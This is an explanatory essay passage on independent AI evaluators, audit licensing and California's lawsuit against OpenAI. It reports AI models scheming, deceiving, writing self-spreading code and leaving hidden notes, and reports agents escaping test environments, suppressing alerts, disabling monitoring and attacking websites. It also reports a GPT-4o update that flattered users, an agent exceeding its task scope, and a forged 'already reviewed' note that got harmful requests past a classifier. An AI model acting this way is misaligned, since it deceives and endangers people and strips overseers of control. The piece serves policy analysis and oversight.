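None of these rules excludes universities or non-profits, but a university department would find some of them hard to meet. Under the EU code, a virology department would have the required expertise, but it might have little experience of testing AI models, and its security may not be good enough. METR and SecureBio could probably meet all three requirements.

Licensing could favour commercial firms more strongly. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", so they could be penalised for missing a danger. A large audit firm can spread that risk over many clients, but a non-profit with a few dozen staff could lose its licence over one bad report. A university might decide that the risk isn't worth taking for work its students can't publish.

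Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and non-profit auditors. They propose an accreditation scheme with several levels and specialty endorsements, so that a university laboratory could qualify to audit biological risks without expertise in a company's chips. They would also create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

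Commercial firms will probably take most of the recurring work if audits become compulsory. They can hire quickly, and developers already know some of them as suppliers. Accenture's Faculty is one of Anthropic's first evaluators. Universities and non-profits might do better at inventing the tests that the firms then run, which would suit academics because they can publish a method more easily than confidential company information. But a firm has little reason to replace a cheap old test with an expensive new one unless the body that licenses the firm requires it.

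### What companies did with the findings

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of the model, even inside the company. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

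Anthropic attributed most of what Apollo found to a fault it had also seen itself, which was that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its prompt. It said it had largely fixed the fault before it released Opus 4 on 22 May. Anthropic didn't overrule Apollo, because it never sold the version Apollo had warned about. But the system card contained no verdict from Apollo on the final version, and readers had only Anthropic's own tests as evidence that the fix had worked. It's also hard to say how much Apollo's advice contributed, since Anthropic knew about the fault and would presumably have fixed it anyway.

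Government testers have had a clearer success. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that American and British testers had attacked several versions of its classifiers before it deployed them. They found, for example, that a false note saying a person had already reviewed the conversation could get a harmful request past an early version. They also found a way of disguising harmful exchanges that Anthropic had missed, and it worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching it.

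OpenAI described a similar case that month, though its product was already on sale. Testers at the US government's centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf. Together, they could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Companies have also gone ahead without a clear result. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 although Apollo had decided it couldn't give a formal assessment in the time available. OpenAI has admitted that it made the wrong decision when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Some of its own testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company relied on good scores and positive reactions from a sample of users, and released the update. The model turned out to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within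 days.

Florida makes a similar allegation about the original launch of GPT-4o. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the claim that OpenAI rushed the launch to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff. The clearest of the lawsuit's allegations concerns employees, not outside evaluators.

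In each of these releases, only the company could realistically have stopped the launch. Apollo could advise against deployment or decline to give a verdict. The American and British testers worked for governments, but they tested by agreement with the companies and had no veto. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine any developer that refuses.

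Companies seem to act fastest when an evaluator reports a specific flaw they can fix without delaying the launch. There are too few public cases to be sure, and most come from the companies, which are more likely to describe a flaw they fixed than one they left. When a company holds back a whole model, the decisive evidence may come from its own staff. OpenAI decided against releasing its next Astra model because the agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro, and OpenAI itself reported the problem.

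### Credibility without power

If evaluators can't stop a release, a company may gain more from them than the public does. The company gets a list of problems to fix, and it can tell customers and politicians that independent experts have examined its models. People may take METR's or Apollo's involvement as a sign of safety without reading what they wrote. Companies also choose their evaluators, as experts complained to Reuters, so they can pick ones whose names will reassure people.

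When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the company cited outside investigators' work as evidence of its good conduct. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said its response to the attack had included publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The investigators had found hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. OpenAI announced its four new assessors in the same week as the lawsuit.

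Evaluators reply that they don't need a veto, because their findings reach people who have power. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions to the models to behave. Legislators drafting rules on monitoring could use that information. California's lawsuit is the best available test of whether such findings are as useful to plaintiffs in court.

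### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

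The first claim could make it far riskier for a company to publish safety claims. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. Institutes that grade such frameworks can only lower a company's score when it breaks a promise, but a court that agreed with Bonta could treat the broken promise as deception.

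The case included outside findings, though not mainly from evaluators who had tested a model by agreement. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that "OpenAI and third parties" discovered further attacks after the one on Hugging Face, but doesn't name the third parties. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that the lawsuit mentions incidents found by outside researchers. The complaint's figures for the number of agents involved also match those from METR's investigation, published in August, but OpenAI released its own report at around the same time, so the match doesn't prove that California relied on METR.

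Another figure in the complaint, about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, matches Hugging Face's reconstruction of the break-in, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes. As the victim, Hugging Face had logs that no evaluator could have demanded.

California also uses OpenAI's publications against it. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI paper that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

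In the state's inquiry, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though losing control of an agent doesn't always mean that it attacked somebody. According to NPR, that is more incidents than outside researchers had discovered. The complaint counts 27 that OpenAI had reported publicly, so an attorney general with subpoena power learned of more than fifty that the company hadn't disclosed. Even so, the state complains that OpenAI mostly answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

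This partly supports the evaluators' reply. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, so outside research helped make the problem public. That research gave officials a reason to ask questions, but they needed legal powers to get fuller answers. Evaluators who want to influence a court might help most by specifying which records an official should demand.

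The lawsuit might produce more evidence. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". But if OpenAI settles before the trial, much of that may stay private.

Ho also said that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Such an order might address an incident described in the complaint. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. A court, unlike an evaluator, could require such a run to stop automatically.

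The money may matter less. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted each customer who read a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the fines.

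Lawsuits like this one could discourage openness, because OpenAI's voluntary disclosures became part of the case against it. A cautious lawyer at another company might advise it to publish less and give evaluators fewer logs. Withholding information is also risky, since the complaint attacks OpenAI for that too, but a company that never tells anyone about an incident may never face a subpoena. This is a good argument for laws that require every developer to report incidents, because careful companies would then be no more exposed to lawsuits than secretive ones.

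States might also hesitate to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that enormous investment from AI companies helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, but Bonta still sued OpenAI. For three years, the federal package that Obernolte and Trahan drafted would block some state laws on how companies build AI, but not general consumer protection laws, so claims like California's first one could probably continue.

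### Insurers and customers

Insurers have less reason than courts to study an evaluator's report. Some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk gains nothing from knowing its size. If governments required developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, insurers would have to set a price and might charge more to a company with unresolved findings.

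Customers can react more quickly, but most of them can't tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one. Face-recognition companies improved their products after *Gender Shades* named them and reported error rates that any buyer could understand. A bank that uses an AI agent would find it much harder to judge a redacted report on whether the agent's developer can detect sabotage. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits of developers that sell to the state, most strictly in fields such as health and defence. A developer that refused an evaluator, or ignored what one found, could then lose a contract without anyone having to prove in court that its model was dangerous.
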